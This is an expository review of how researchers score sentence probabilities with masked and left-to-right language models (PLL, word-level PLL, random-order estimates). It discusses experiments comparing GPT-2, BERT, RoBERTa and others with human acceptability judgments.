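The probability of a two-word sentence can be computed by multiplying the probability of the first word by the probability of the second given the first, or by multiplying the probability of the second word by the probability of the first given the second. The two results should be equal, but nothing in a masked model's training forces them to be. *CONTESTS* (2024), a paper on this kind of inconsistency, gives a toy case in which each word is either "y" or "n". A model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being "y", and the first word a 0.9 probability of being "y" if the second is, so the sentence "y y" has a probability of 0.81. But the same model gives the first word a 0.1 probability of being "y", and the second a 0.1 probability if the first is, which makes the probability of "y y" 0.01.

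GPT-2 cannot contradict itself like this, because it predicts in only one order. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the difference by counting. With two possible words there are four possible two-word sentences. Their probabilities add up to 1, so any three of them fix the fourth. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three numbers: the probability that the first word is "y", and the probability that the second is "y" after each possible first word. A masked model supplies four, one for each position and each possible neighbor, and four independent numbers will seldom fit a single set of probabilities. For a vocabulary of V tokens and sentences of L tokens, the counts are:

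numbers needed = V^L − 1

numbers a masked model supplies with one token hidden = L × (V^L − V^(L−1))

For eight-token sentences and a large vocabulary, a masked language model produces almost eight times as many independent numbers as are needed to define a probability distribution over those sentences.

Young and colleagues also measured how far RoBERTa contradicts itself. One of their sentences was "Brown cats are the most common type of pets in America", with "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs" as alternative openings. There are two routes for working out how much more probable "Brown cats" is than "White dogs", one through "Brown dogs" and one through "White cats":

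P(cats | Brown) / P(dogs | Brown) × P(Brown | dogs) / P(White | dogs)

P(Brown | cats) / P(White | cats) × P(cats | White) / P(dogs | White)

In a consistent model the two products are equal. Young and colleagues collected 7,431 such sets of four, calculated one of the eight probabilities from the other seven, and compared the result with RoBERTa's own value. The two values differed by 0.84 in log-probability for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.79 for the larger, so one probability was more than twice the other. They describe their way of choosing the alternatives as somewhat unprincipled, and other choices could change these figures.

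### A mistaken proof and its correction

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, argued that BERT is a Markov random field and therefore defines a probability for every sentence. Such a model gives each sequence a positive score, then divides that score by the total for all sequences to get a probability. In their version, the logarithm of a sentence's score is a sum over its positions. Each term is the logit (the value before conversion to a probability) that BERT computes for the actual token when that position is masked.

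Nobody can compute the total, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6.6 × 10^35 sequences of eight tokens. But the total is the same for all sentences of one length, so it can be ignored when ranking them. Wang and Cho proposed ranking sentences by the sum alone but did not test this. Their experiments were about generating text, and people rated BERT's sentences slightly less fluent than those of GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2.

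Colleagues at New York University then found an error in the paper, which Cho acknowledged in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF*. The paper had assumed that BERT's prediction for a masked word is the probability of that word under the random field. But replacing "dog" with "cat" in "The dog barked loudly" changes the terms for "barked" and "loudly" as well as the term for the replaced word, because BERT uses "dog" to predict those words. The field's probability for "dog" depends on all of these terms, while BERT's prediction covers only the term for "dog" itself. Cho concluded that there may be no joint distribution from which BERT's predictions can easily be derived.

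Researchers can still rank sentences by adding up BERT's scores. Salazar and colleagues note that one can define a sentence's probability by raising e to the power of its pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) and dividing by the total over all sentences. But BERT didn't learn this probability, so experiments have to test whether it agrees with human judgment.

### What PLL measures

Salazar and colleagues illustrate PLL with the string "San Francisco", which they scored with GPT-2 and RoBERTa:

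| Model | "San" | "Francisco" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, log-probability | −7.749 | −0.944 | −8.693 |
| RoBERTa, PLL | −0.006 | −1.000 | −1.006 |

GPT-2 and RoBERTa give "Francisco" nearly the same probability given "San", a little over a third. They differ on "San" because GPT-2 predicts it with no context, while RoBERTa predicts it from "Francisco". No term in the PLL reflects how rarely people mention the city.

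If the PLL of −1.006 for "San Francisco" were a log-probability, 37 percent of all two-word strings would be "San Francisco". If "Los Angeles" and "Hong Kong" had the same score, the three probabilities would add up to 110 percent. Salazar and colleagues still see an advantage in using PLL to judge acceptability, since naming an unusual place doesn't make a sentence worse. In their view, PLL measures how well the words of a sentence fit together, whereas log-probability measures how likely anyone is to produce the sentence.

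They tested this on the 67,000 English pairs of BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, where a model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. GPT-2 was right on 82.6 percent of pairs, the larger BERT on 84.8 percent and the larger RoBERTa on 86.5 percent, while individual people agreed with the labels 88.6 percent of the time. The gain was largest for a few kinds of error. For example, English allows "Who does Amanda find while thinking about Lucille?" but not "Who does Amanda find Lucille while thinking about?". GPT-2 gave the second question the higher score and BERT the first. GPT-2 was right on 71.7 percent of the pairs that test such restrictions on questions, and RoBERTa on 83.4 percent. The masked models did worse than GPT-2 on quantifiers, words such as "every" and "few".

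Salazar and colleagues attribute the gains to scoring each word using the words before and after it. RoBERTa's lead could also come from its training text, which was four times as large as GPT-2's. The amount of training text can't explain BERT's lead, because BERT learned from less than half as much text as GPT-2, and even the smaller BERT scored higher than GPT-2, at 84.2 percent.

PLL also needs a different length correction. The first few words of a sentence lower GPT-2's score the most, because it has little context for predicting them. The terms of a PLL are about equally large at every position, so the total grows in proportion to sentence length. Salazar and colleagues therefore recommend dividing PLL by PenLP's length penalty with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.8, so that the penalty also grows linearly with length.

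### Words in several pieces

The mutual prediction that helps "San Francisco" causes trouble inside long words. BERT's vocabulary has no single token for "souvenir", so it reads the word as "so", "uven" and "ir". When PLL hides one of these pieces, the other two stay visible, and hardly any other piece fits between or beside them. A rare word can therefore score well even where it is a surprising choice. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed this effect and proposed a correction, which also hides the pieces of the word to the right of the target:

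word-level PLL(sentence) = the sum, over all tokens, of log P(token | all the other words, and the earlier pieces of the same word)

Suppose the sentence is "She painted the beehive" and the model splits the last word into "bee" and "hive". The table uses invented probabilities to compare PLL with the word-level version and with a stricter variant that hides the whole word for every prediction. "Bee" has a probability of 0.4 when "hive" is visible and 0.0001 when "hive" is hidden. "Hive" has a probability of 0.05 when "bee" is visible and 0.00002 when "bee" is hidden.

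| Score | "bee" | "hive" | Total for "beehive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLL | −0.9, "hive" visible | −3.0, "bee" visible | −3.9 |
| Word-level PLL | −9.2, "hive" hidden | −3.0, "bee" visible | −12.2 |
| Whole word hidden | −9.2, "hive" hidden | −10.8, "bee" hidden | −20.0 |

PLL gives "beehive" 4,000 times the probability that word-level PLL does. PLL's score is too high, but word-level PLL's is too low, because it hides the whole word and the model has to guess "hive" without knowing that the word begins with "bee".

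Kauf and Ivanova compared the scores on 782 pairs of short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir", in which BERT splits about a fifth of the words. Longer sentences should on average be less probable, and common words should score higher than rare ones. PLL instead gave better scores to sentences with more tokens and greatly overrated rare words, while word-level PLL met both expectations. Its scores also correlated much better with GPT-2's, which shows that they are easier to compare across models but not that they are closer to human judgment.

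The correction made little difference on BLiMP, where the labels come from linguists and people mostly agree with them. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. The last column gives the masked model's score when everything to the right of the target is hidden, as it is for GPT-2.

| Model | PLL | Word-level PLL | Whole word hidden | All later text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
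| BERT, smaller | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| BERT, larger | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 80.4 |

The two sentences of a BLiMP pair share most of their words, so any inflation in their scores largely cancels out. BERT does little better than guessing when it scores sentences from left to right with the chain rule, which would be the simplest remedy for the inflation (last column). This is probably because its developers hid only 15 percent of the tokens in training, so it had almost no practice at predicting a word without the rest of the sentence.

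Kauf and Ivanova list limits of their method. The number of blanks reveals how many pieces the hidden word has, which narrows the possibilities. They tested only English, and the method may work less well for languages that build long words from many parts. The correction applies only within words, so the model can still use "San" to predict "Francisco" and "Francisco" to predict "San".

### Averaging over random orders

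Golan and colleagues returned to the chain rule. To score an eight-word sentence, they start with all eight words hidden and pick a random order in which to predict them, for example starting with the fifth word, then the second, then the eighth. The model predicts the fifth word from seven blanks. The program then fills in the fifth word, and the model predicts the second from the fifth and six blanks, and so on until the sentence is complete. The eight log-probabilities add up to a score for that order. Because different orders give different scores, Golan and colleagues took the mean over 100 random orders out of a possible 40,320.

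Within one order, each piece of evidence counts only once. If the model predicts "San" with "Francisco" visible, it must already have predicted "Francisco" with "San" hidden. A word in several pieces gets the same treatment, with all orders of its pieces counting equally. For "beehive", the formula is

log P(beehive) = ½ [log P(bee | hive hidden) + log P(hive | bee)] + ½ [log P(hive | bee hidden) + log P(bee | hive)]

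With the invented probabilities above, starting with "bee" gives −12.2 and starting with "hive" gives −11.7, so the average is about −12. Golan and colleagues also restricted each blank to tokens of the right type, so a fragment could not fill a blank meant for a whole word. This limited the comparison to eight-word sentences.

The orders agreed fairly well. For RoBERTa on ordinary sentences, the standard deviation across orders was about 6 percent of the mean. For a sentence with a log-probability of −50, that is about 3, or a factor of 20 in probability. Averaging 100 orders reduces the error to about 0.3.

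One objection is that every order begins by predicting words in a sentence that is entirely or mostly blank, which the models seldom saw in training. BERT's poor results with all later text hidden suggest that such predictions can be bad. Random orders are less extreme than hiding all later text, because the words already filled in usually lie on both sides of the target. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may not be the best possible, and that this could partly explain why the masked models did worse than GPT-2 in their main experiment.

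### PLL against the random-order estimate

Golan and colleagues then tested their random-order estimate against PLL. They scored sentences both ways with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a 2020 transformer that learned to detect which tokens another network had replaced. For each model they constructed 40 sentence pairs, changing words one at a time to make the two scores disagree as strongly as possible. Thirty people saw all 120 pairs and chose the sentence in each that they would be more likely to encounter. For all three models, the random-order estimate matched people's choices considerably better than PLL did, and the difference was statistically significant.

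One of the pairs on which BERT's PLL failed worst was this:

| Sentence | PLL | Random-order estimate | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I found so many in things and called. | −55.14 | −55.89 | 30 |
| Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone. | −22.84 | −162.31 | 0 |

Neither string is a good sentence, but nobody chose the second. The two methods give the first string nearly the same score, so almost all of their disagreement is about the second, the one about Khrushchev. PLL scores it 32 higher than the first in log-probability, a factor of about 100 trillion, while the random-order estimate scores it 106 lower.

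Golan and colleagues trace the failure to long words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Suppose BERT's tokenizer splits "Khrushchev" into "Kh", "rush" and "chev" (an invented split). Each piece is almost certain when the other two are visible, so all three terms are close to zero, and none reflects how unlikely "Khrushchev" is at the start of a sentence about goldfish. Under the chain rule, the model has to predict at least one piece while the other two are hidden, which gives a large negative term. "Schizophrenic" and "disproportionately" probably gain in the same way. A search for strings with a high PLL will therefore tend to find strings containing such words. The other bad failures included "Brezhnev ingenuity disembarking Acapulco methamphetamine arthropods unaccompanied Khrushchev", to which ELECTRA gave a PLL of −34.00 and a random-order estimate of −230.97.

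Split words may be only part of the explanation. RoBERTa gave "Buying something breathes or crawls aesthetically to decorate" a PLL of −9.78, much higher than the −36.58 it gave the string that all 30 people chose. Most of the words in the quoted string are short and common, so RoBERTa may also have been predicting whole words from one another. If so, word-level PLL would fix only part of the problem. The experiment used the original PLL and did not test the word-level version on such pairs.

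The flaw did not appear when Golan and colleagues applied both scores to 90 random pairs of Reddit sentences, where PLL predicted people's choices at least as well as the random-order estimate. Ordinary sentences contain few words that are both rare and out of place, so the inflated terms seldom decide which sentence scores higher. The experiment therefore gives little reason to distrust PLL results on everyday text, such as the ratings of translated Wikipedia sentences, but strong reason not to use PLL on strings that a search procedure has optimized or on text full of technical terms.

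The choice of score also complicates the comparison with GPT-2. Masked models beat GPT-2 in studies that scored them with PLL, but lost to it in the main experiment by Golan and colleagues, which used the random-order estimate. The sentences differed too, so the choice of score can't fully explain the reversal. PLL would probably have made the masked models look worse on the constructed strings.

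### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use PLL with some correction for words split into several tokens. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) uses Kauf and Ivanova's word-level masking to score its masked models on BLiMP. The paper on *CardioLM* (2026), a set of language models for cardiology, uses both the original PLL and the word-level version, because the original might unfairly favor general-purpose models over specialized ones.

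*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder correction, which hides a fixed number of tokens starting with the target, whether or not they belong to the same word. It tries hiding one token, which is the original PLL, and six, then reports the better result for each task. Choosing the setting after seeing the results makes the models look somewhat better than either setting would alone.

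In *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) also note that the original PLL inflates the scores of split words and that the word-level version avoids this. They asked 260 native speakers of Romanian to choose between the sentences in minimal pairs, and used SLOR to compare their choices with those of several models. RoBERT, a masked model for Romanian, agreed with a participant 89.8 percent of the time, against 88.1 percent for a Romanian version of GPT-2. Two participants agreed with each other 93.1 percent of the time.

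Researchers probably prefer PLL and its variants to the random-order estimate partly because they require less computation. An eight-token sentence takes eight predictions with PLL and 800 with 100 random orders.

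## Sentence pairs on which two models disagree

Lau and colleagues found that BERT predicted people's ratings better than GPT-2 did, but Golan and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) found the opposite ranking. Golan's team searched for controversial pairs, in which two models each give the higher probability to a different sentence, and asked people which sentence they preferred. At most one model can match people's preference, so every pair exposes an error, and the researchers don't need a theory of where the errors lie.

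The researchers compared nine models. They trained a 2-gram model, a 3-gram model, a simple recurrent network (RNN) and an LSTM themselves, on about 300 million words of Reddit comments, Wikipedia articles, out-of-copyright books and local news. The other five were transformers that companies had already trained. One was the largest version of GPT-2, which reads from left to right. The other four, BERT, RoBERTa, XLM and ELECTRA, are masked models, which the researchers scored with their random-order estimate. XLM has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it on several languages and gave it extra tasks, such as filling in a hidden word with the help of a translation.

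### Why random pairs cannot tell the models apart

The researchers began with 90 random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit. All nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, and none was significantly below the noise ceiling (here and below, its lower estimate). No model did significantly better than any other, so this test did not distinguish GPT-2 from the 2-gram model, which is a table of word pairs.

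The test fails because the models mostly agree. On average, two models gave the higher probability to the same sentence in 84.5 percent of the pairs. GPT-2 and RoBERTa agreed on 84 of the 90, so only six pairs could show a difference between them. Even if every participant had sided with GPT-2 on all six, its accuracy would have been only 6.7 points higher than RoBERTa's. Collecting 100 pairs on which they disagree would require about 1,500 random pairs.

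Golan and colleagues think ordinary text makes models look better than they are in other experiments too. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) reported that GPT-2 accounted for about 100 percent of the explainable variation in brain responses to natural sentences. Golan and colleagues give two reasons why a model could do this even if its sentence probabilities match human judgments poorly. First, Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a regression from the model's internal activity to the brain data, and a regression can pick out the useful part of that activity. Second, a strong statistical model can succeed on ordinary text by using features that are only correlated with the ones that matter to people. Rakocevic (2021), in *Synthesizing controversial sentences for testing the brain-predictivity of language models*, addressed the same problem by generating sentences for which different models predict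 different brain responses.

### Picking controversial pairs from Reddit

The simpler way to get controversial pairs is to search existing text. The researchers had every model score 231,725 eight-word sentences from Reddit. Raw log-probabilities are hard to compare across models (the 2-gram model gives about −110 to some sentences that get −50 from GPT-2), so they replaced each score with its rank within the model, from 0 for the least probable sentence to 1 for the most probable. For two models A and B, they then looked for two sentences s1 and s2 that

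minimize rank_A(s1) + rank_B(s2), subject to rank_B(s1) ≥ 0.5 and rank_A(s2) ≥ 0.5

Sentence s1 thus ranks as low as possible for A but in the upper half for B, and the reverse is true of s2. Only 85,749 of the sentences ranked in the lower half for one model and the upper half for another, but they can still form 3.7 billion pairs. The nine models form 36 pairs, and a solver chose ten sentence pairs for each model pair, 360 in all, without using any sentence twice.

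The pair below is one of GPT-2's worst failures in this set. The last column gives how many of ten people thought they were more likely to encounter that sentence than the other.

| Sentence | GPT-2 | ELECTRA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust is generally caused by salt and sand. | −50.72 | −38.54 | 10 |
| Where is Vernon Roche when you need him. | −32.26 | −58.26 | 0 |

GPT-2 assigns the sentence about Vernon Roche 100 million times the probability of the one about rust, while ELECTRA assigns it a probability about 370 million times lower. Roche is a character in the *Witcher* video games. Most people have never heard of him, but his name may have appeared in GPT-2's training text, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-2 isn't obviously wrong about how often such a sentence appears on Reddit. The participants' choices are opinions about frequency, and nobody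 counted how often the sentences actually occur.

### Rewriting a sentence word by word

People wrote all the sentences in the Reddit collection, so searching it can't reveal how a model scores strings that nobody would write. Golan and colleagues therefore also constructed sentences. They started from a natural sentence n and changed its words to lower the probability under model A without lowering it under model B:

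s* = the sentence s with the lowest log P_A(s), subject to log P_B(s) ≥ log P_B(n)

The program picks one of the eight positions and searches a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that lowers A's score the most while keeping B's score at least as high as it was for the original sentence. It then moves to another position, and stops after eight attempts in a row without improvement. No word may appear twice in a sentence, except for 42 determiners and prepositions. The researchers then repeated the search from the same natural sentence with the two models' roles reversed.

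The program started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". When it lowered GPT-2's probability and held ELECTRA's steady, it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". When it lowered ELECTRA's and held GPT-2's steady, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". In the next example, which includes the numbers, the program lowered the 2-gram model's probability and held GPT-2's steady.

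| Sentence | 2-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| I always cover for him and make excuses. (natural) | −106.95 | −36.46 | 10 |
| We either wish for it or ourselves do. (rewritten) | −122.28 | −36.15 | 0 |

The rewritten sentence keeps only the word "for" from the original. It is about 4.5 million times less probable than the original under the 2-gram model, but 1.4 times more probable under GPT-2. All ten people chose the original.

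The search was more thorough for some models than for others. For the n-gram and recurrent models, the program could score all 29,157 replacements at each step. GPT-2 is slower, so the program normally considered only words that GPT-2 gave a log-probability of at least −10 (about 1 in 22,000) after the preceding words. The masked models are slower still, so the program used a regression to predict which replacements were worth scoring and gave up on a position after five failures. The comparison is therefore not perfectly even, though it is hard to tell which models this helped.

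For each pair of models, the researchers made 100 sets of three sentences, one natural and two rewritten. They kept the ten sets in which the rewriting had lowered the two probabilities the most, while requiring that the ten natural sentences cover the whole range from improbable to probable for each model. Without this requirement, most of the natural sentences chosen would have been improbable, because those led to stronger disagreements.

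### The experiment

One hundred native English speakers in the United States took part through Prolific, an online recruitment service. They made each choice by pressing one of three buttons under the sentence they chose, marked somewhat confident, confident and very confident. The researchers divided the participants into ten groups of ten and gave each group its own sentences.

Each participant judged 165 pairs. Of these, 144 came from the 36 pairings of models, with four pairs for each: a controversial pair from Reddit, a pair of rewritten sentences, and two pairs that each contained a natural sentence and one of its rewritten versions. Nine more were random Reddit pairs. The remaining 12 were attention checks, in which participants chose between a natural sentence and the same words in scrambled order. The 21 people who got fewer than 11 of these right were replaced. Someone who guessed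 would pass about 0.3 percent of the time.

For controversial pairs, the researchers calculated each model's accuracy using only the pairs they had chosen or built to test it. They ran significance tests across the ten groups, so a result had to hold for different people and different sentences.

### Who matched people, and on which pairs

The table gives the results by type of pair. The second column is the share of pairs on which at least nine of the ten people made the same choice. If everyone guessed, that share would be about 2 percent.

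| Type of pair | People nearly unanimous | Models' results | Not significantly below the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from Reddit | 52.2% | No significant differences | All nine |
| Controversial, from Reddit | 36.6% | GPT-2 beat all but RoBERTa; 2-gram worst | GPT-2, RoBERTa, ELECTRA |
| Two rewritten sentences | 60.0% | GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA beat the other six | GPT-2 |
| Natural against rewritten, where the model's score for the original had been held | 67.6%* | All nine below 50% | None |

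*This figure covers all pairs of a natural and a rewritten sentence.

On controversial pairs, where two models disagree, each answer agrees with exactly one of them. Their accuracies on a pair therefore add up to 100 percent, and the average over all nine models is always 50 percent. The RNN and the two n-gram models were far below 50 percent on pairs of rewritten sentences, which means people usually agreed with the other model, though all three did better than chance on random pairs. GPT-2 came out ahead of every other model, and the 2-gram model came out behind every other model.

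"Not significantly below the noise ceiling" is also a weaker result than it sounds, because people disagreed most about the controversial Reddit pairs, and disagreement lowers the ceiling. The test also uses only ten groups, so it can miss a moderate gap. GPT-2's result on rewritten pairs is more impressive, because people agreed more often on those pairs and every other model was significantly below the ceiling.

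The models failed most clearly on the natural sentences. If a model's probabilities match people's judgments, people should choose a rewritten sentence at least half the time when the model gives it at least as high a probability as the original. For all nine models, people chose the rewritten sentence less than half the time. In the ten pairs where the program lowered the 2-gram model's probability without lowering GPT-2's, people chose the rewritten sentence only 22 times out of 100. The 2-gram model agreed with people's choices on these pairs much more often than GPT-2 did.

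This doesn't make the 2-gram model a better judge, because the search determined which model's score would fall. In each full pass over a sentence, the program has more than 200,000 possible replacements and picks ones that GPT-2 overrates. People usually prefer the natural sentence to a rewritten one, so any model whose score the program lowered will tend to agree with them. When Golan and colleagues evaluated each model on the pairs in which its own score had to fall, none, including the simplest, was significantly below the ceiling.

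The phrase "below chance" also makes the errors sound larger than they are. Golan and colleagues list one severe failure for each model, and in eight of the nine the model's log-probabilities for the two sentences are within 0.9 of each other. BERT, for example, gives "There were no guns in the Bronze Age" −48.48 and "There is rich finds from the Bronze Age" −48.46. A gap that small effectively predicts that people will be evenly split, but the accuracy measure counts it as choosing the ungrammatical sentence. BERT still failed on this pair, since all ten people chose the grammatical sentence. In some pairs the preference had little to do with grammar. All ten people preferred "This is why I will never understand boys" to "This is why I will never kiss boys", but RoBERTa gave the second a slightly higher probability.

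GPT-2's largest errors are on pairs in which both sentences were rewritten. For example, it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40.45 and "You can reach his stories on an instant" −64.92, which makes the first about 40 billion times as probable. RoBERTa scored the second higher, at −59.98 against −90.87, and all ten people preferred it.

Golan and colleagues also looked for biases behind the models' errors. They measured how closely related the words in each sentence were, using the same kind of word representations as Wang and colleagues. On rewritten pairs, GPT-2, both recurrent networks and both n-gram models favored sentences with unrelated words more often than people did, while ELECTRA favored sentences with related words. The RNN and the n-gram models also tended to favor sentences with rare words, and ELECTRA and XLM tended to favor sentences with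 common ones.

### Counting confidence

To compare all nine models on all the pairs at once, the researchers used a measure that takes account of how sure people were and how far apart the model's two scores were. They turned the six buttons into numbers from −2.5 (very confident in the first sentence) to +2.5 (very confident in the second). For the model, they took the log-probability of the second sentence minus that of the first. They then ranked the sizes of these numbers within each person and within each model, put the plus and minus signs back, and calculated

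agreement = the sum over pairs of (person's signed rank × model's signed rank) / (1² + 2² + ... + n²)

where n is the number of pairs. Suppose that a person gives three pairs +2.5, −0.5 and +1.5, and that the model's differences are +4, +1 and +12. The person's signed ranks are +3, −1 and +2, and the model's are +2, +1 and +3. The agreement is (6 − 1 + 6) / 14, or 0.79. The model got the second pair wrong, but this costs it little because neither the person nor the model had a strong preference.

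On this measure GPT-2 ranked first, followed by RoBERTa, ELECTRA, BERT, then XLM and the LSTM, and finally the RNN and the n-gram models. All nine were significantly below the noise ceiling. The ranking applies to this collection of sentences, most of which the researchers chose or built because models disagree about them. On everyday text, the differences would be too small for the random pairs to detect.

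### Does word prediction alone fit people best?

Among the five transformers, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA matched human judgments best. Golan and colleagues observe that these three were trained only on word-level tasks, whereas BERT's training also included next-sentence prediction and XLM's included cross-lingual tasks. They take this as a sign that predicting words locally brings a model closer to human language comprehension, but the experiment only weakly supports this.

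The best comparison is between BERT and RoBERTa, which have the same architecture, but RoBERTa's developers changed more than the training task. According to the figures in *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020), training RoBERTa took about 17 times as much computation as training BERT. BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, and the large ELECTRA from 33 billion tokens that also included web pages and news. RoBERTa and GPT-2 also learned from more text than BERT did, and from more varied sources. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control the training data and that their results don't explain why a model fails.

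The scoring method may also have put BERT at a disadvantage. The random-order estimate starts with every word blanked out, and BERT fell far behind RoBERTa when Kauf and Ivanova hid all the text after the target word. So some of BERT's deficit in the experiment may reflect how it handles blanks rather than what it has learned about sentences.

The article leaves out a detail that ELECTRA's place in the argument depends on. ELECTRA consists of a small network, the generator, which fills in hidden tokens as BERT does, and a larger one, the discriminator, which labels each token in the result as original or replaced. Clark and colleagues discard the generator after training, and "ELECTRA" normally refers to the discriminator. But the discriminator gives only the probability that each token is original, while the random-order estimate requires a probability for every word in the vocabulary at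 each blank.

Golan and colleagues don't say which ELECTRA network they used, but their procedure needs the generator, which Google released as a separate model for filling in hidden words. The weights file for Google's *electra-large-generator* is 205 megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 51 million parameters, compared with 335 million for the large discriminator. If this is the network in the experiment, the third-best model is a small masked model, trained on the same kind of task as BERT and less than a sixth of its size. Its success would not show whether learning to detect replaced words makes a model more like people. It would suggest that something other than size held BERT back, possibly the amount of training, the kind of text or the next-sentence task.

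The n-gram and recurrent models also learned only to predict words, and most of them did worst, so word prediction alone is not enough to do well. But they were also much smaller than the transformers and learned from much less text. Separating the effect of the training task from the effects of size and amount of text would require models that differ only in the training task, which Golan and colleagues suggest as a next step.

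Part of GPT-2's lead may come from the random-order estimate, since any error in it counts against only the masked models. GPT-2 was also the largest model in the experiment, with 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as BERT.

### Why Lau and colleagues ranked BERT ahead

The two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Lau and colleagues did not test RoBERTa or ELECTRA, and Golan and colleagues did not test XLNet. The disagreement is about BERT and GPT-2, and the studies tested even these under different conditions:

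| | Lau and colleagues | Golan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 250 from Wikipedia, most of them damaged by machine translation, all in lower case | About 1,500 pairs of eight-word sentences, most of them chosen or built to divide two models |
| Question to people | How natural is this sentence? | Which sentence are you more likely to encounter? |
| Version of GPT-2 | Medium, 340 million parameters | Largest, 1.5 billion parameters |
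| Score for BERT | PLL, corrected for length | Average over random orders |
| Better match to people | BERT | GPT-2 |

Length correction is the easiest of these differences to rule out. Without it, the correlation with people's ratings in the study by Lau and colleagues was 0.33 for GPT-2, 0.51 for the BERT trained with capitals and 0.59 for the BERT trained without them. PenLP, which corrects for length, reduced the two BERTs' leads over GPT-2 from 0.18 and 0.26 to 0.07 and 0.14. Golan and colleagues fitted a regression to predict people's choices from the raw log-probability and two length-corrected versions. The extra measures raised accuracy by about 1 percent on average and did not change the order of the models, as one would expect when all sentences have eight words.

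The source of the sentences probably matters more. Lau and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia, which makes up a large part of BERT's training text, while OpenAI had removed Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's. Golan and colleagues took their natural sentences from Reddit, and OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users linked to. Each study tested the models on text closer to the training data of the model that matched human judgments better.

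The questions also differed, and each suits the score that the researchers chose. An unusual name should hardly lower a naturalness rating, and it usually lowers PLL less than it lowers a log-probability. When people must say which sentence they are more likely to encounter, an unfamiliar name or subject is a good reason to choose the other one, and a true log-probability reflects that unfamiliarity. But the match is loose, because PLL did at least as well as the random-order estimate on the random Reddit pairs, where people also answered the question about likelihood.

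The best evidence that reading in both directions helps is XLNet's gain when Lau and colleagues let it use the words on both sides, but that switch also replaced a true chain-rule probability with a PLL-type score, so the gain could come from the kind of score instead. Because XLNet is trained to predict words in many orders, its chain-rule probabilities could be averaged over random orders to keep two-sided context without the double counting, but neither study did this.

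Searching for disagreements reveals small differences between models, but it also gives weight to strange sentences. GPT-2's advantage over RoBERTa was not significant on the Reddit pairs, even the controversial ones, and appeared only when the researchers added rewritten sentences and accounted for people's confidence. GPT-2's advantage over BERT was larger and appeared on the Reddit pairs, but differences in training text, model size and scoring method could explain it. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether left-to-right or two-sided prediction more closely resembles human judgment.

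### Newer models

All nine models date from 2020 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Golan and colleagues thought that stronger next-word prediction might close the gap between models and people, or that models might need other abilities, such as representing the world and other people. All their sentences were in English and eight words long, which rules out most long-distance grammatical dependencies. The method also cannot find errors that both models in a comparison make.

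*Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), a later study, gives indirect evidence. The researchers showed 126 native English speakers 500 pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of their phrases, such as "She picked up the book" and "She picked the book up". People marked on a scale from 1 to 7 which version sounded more natural, and the researchers correlated their answers with the scores of 12 models. The GPT-2 family and OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, matched people better than Llama-3 and Mistral did, so a newer and larger model isn't necessarily a better match. The correlations were particularly low for one type of reordering. This comparison is milder than the one by Golan and colleagues, because the two sentences contain the same words and both are usually acceptable.

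On minimal pairs, newer models predict how widely people accept a sentence as well as which sentence they prefer. For two later OpenAI models, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) found correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 between how surprising a sentence was relative to its partner and how many people accepted it. However, linguists wrote those sentences to test particular rules. A model can do well on them and still fail on pairs built to mislead it.

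One comparison in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests whether a model gives a higher probability to a possible but unlikely event than to an impossible one whose words are closely related. Six open models from the Yi and SmolLM families did so in only 23 to 36 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers found this weakness by reasoning about what might mislead a model, without a search program. The models seem to have given too much weight to related words. Golan and colleagues found the same bias in ELECTRA and the opposite bias in GPT-2.

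## Models that differ only in size or training objective

Golan and colleagues compared models that differed in training text, size and objective, so their ranking can't show which of these differences made GPT-2 match people's choices best. Other comparisons use models trained on the same text. Some developers have released families of models that differ only in size, and some researchers have trained small models with different objectives on the same small corpora. The evidence on size includes graded acceptability ratings, but the evidence on objective comes almost entirely from sentence pairs.

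### Fitting the corrections to people's ratings

SLOR corrects every model's probabilities for word frequency and length in the same way. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, estimated the size of each correction from people's ratings, separately for each model. They call the resulting score MORCELA:

MORCELA(s) = (log P(s) − β × log Pu(s) + γ) / |s|

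Pu(s) and |s| are the same as in SLOR. The number β sets how much of the frequency correction to apply, and γ is a constant added before the division by length. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. To find the best values for a model, Tjuatja and colleagues fitted a linear regression,

rating ≈ a × log P(s) / |s| + b × log Pu(s) / |s| + c / |s| + d

and set β = −b/a and γ = c/a.

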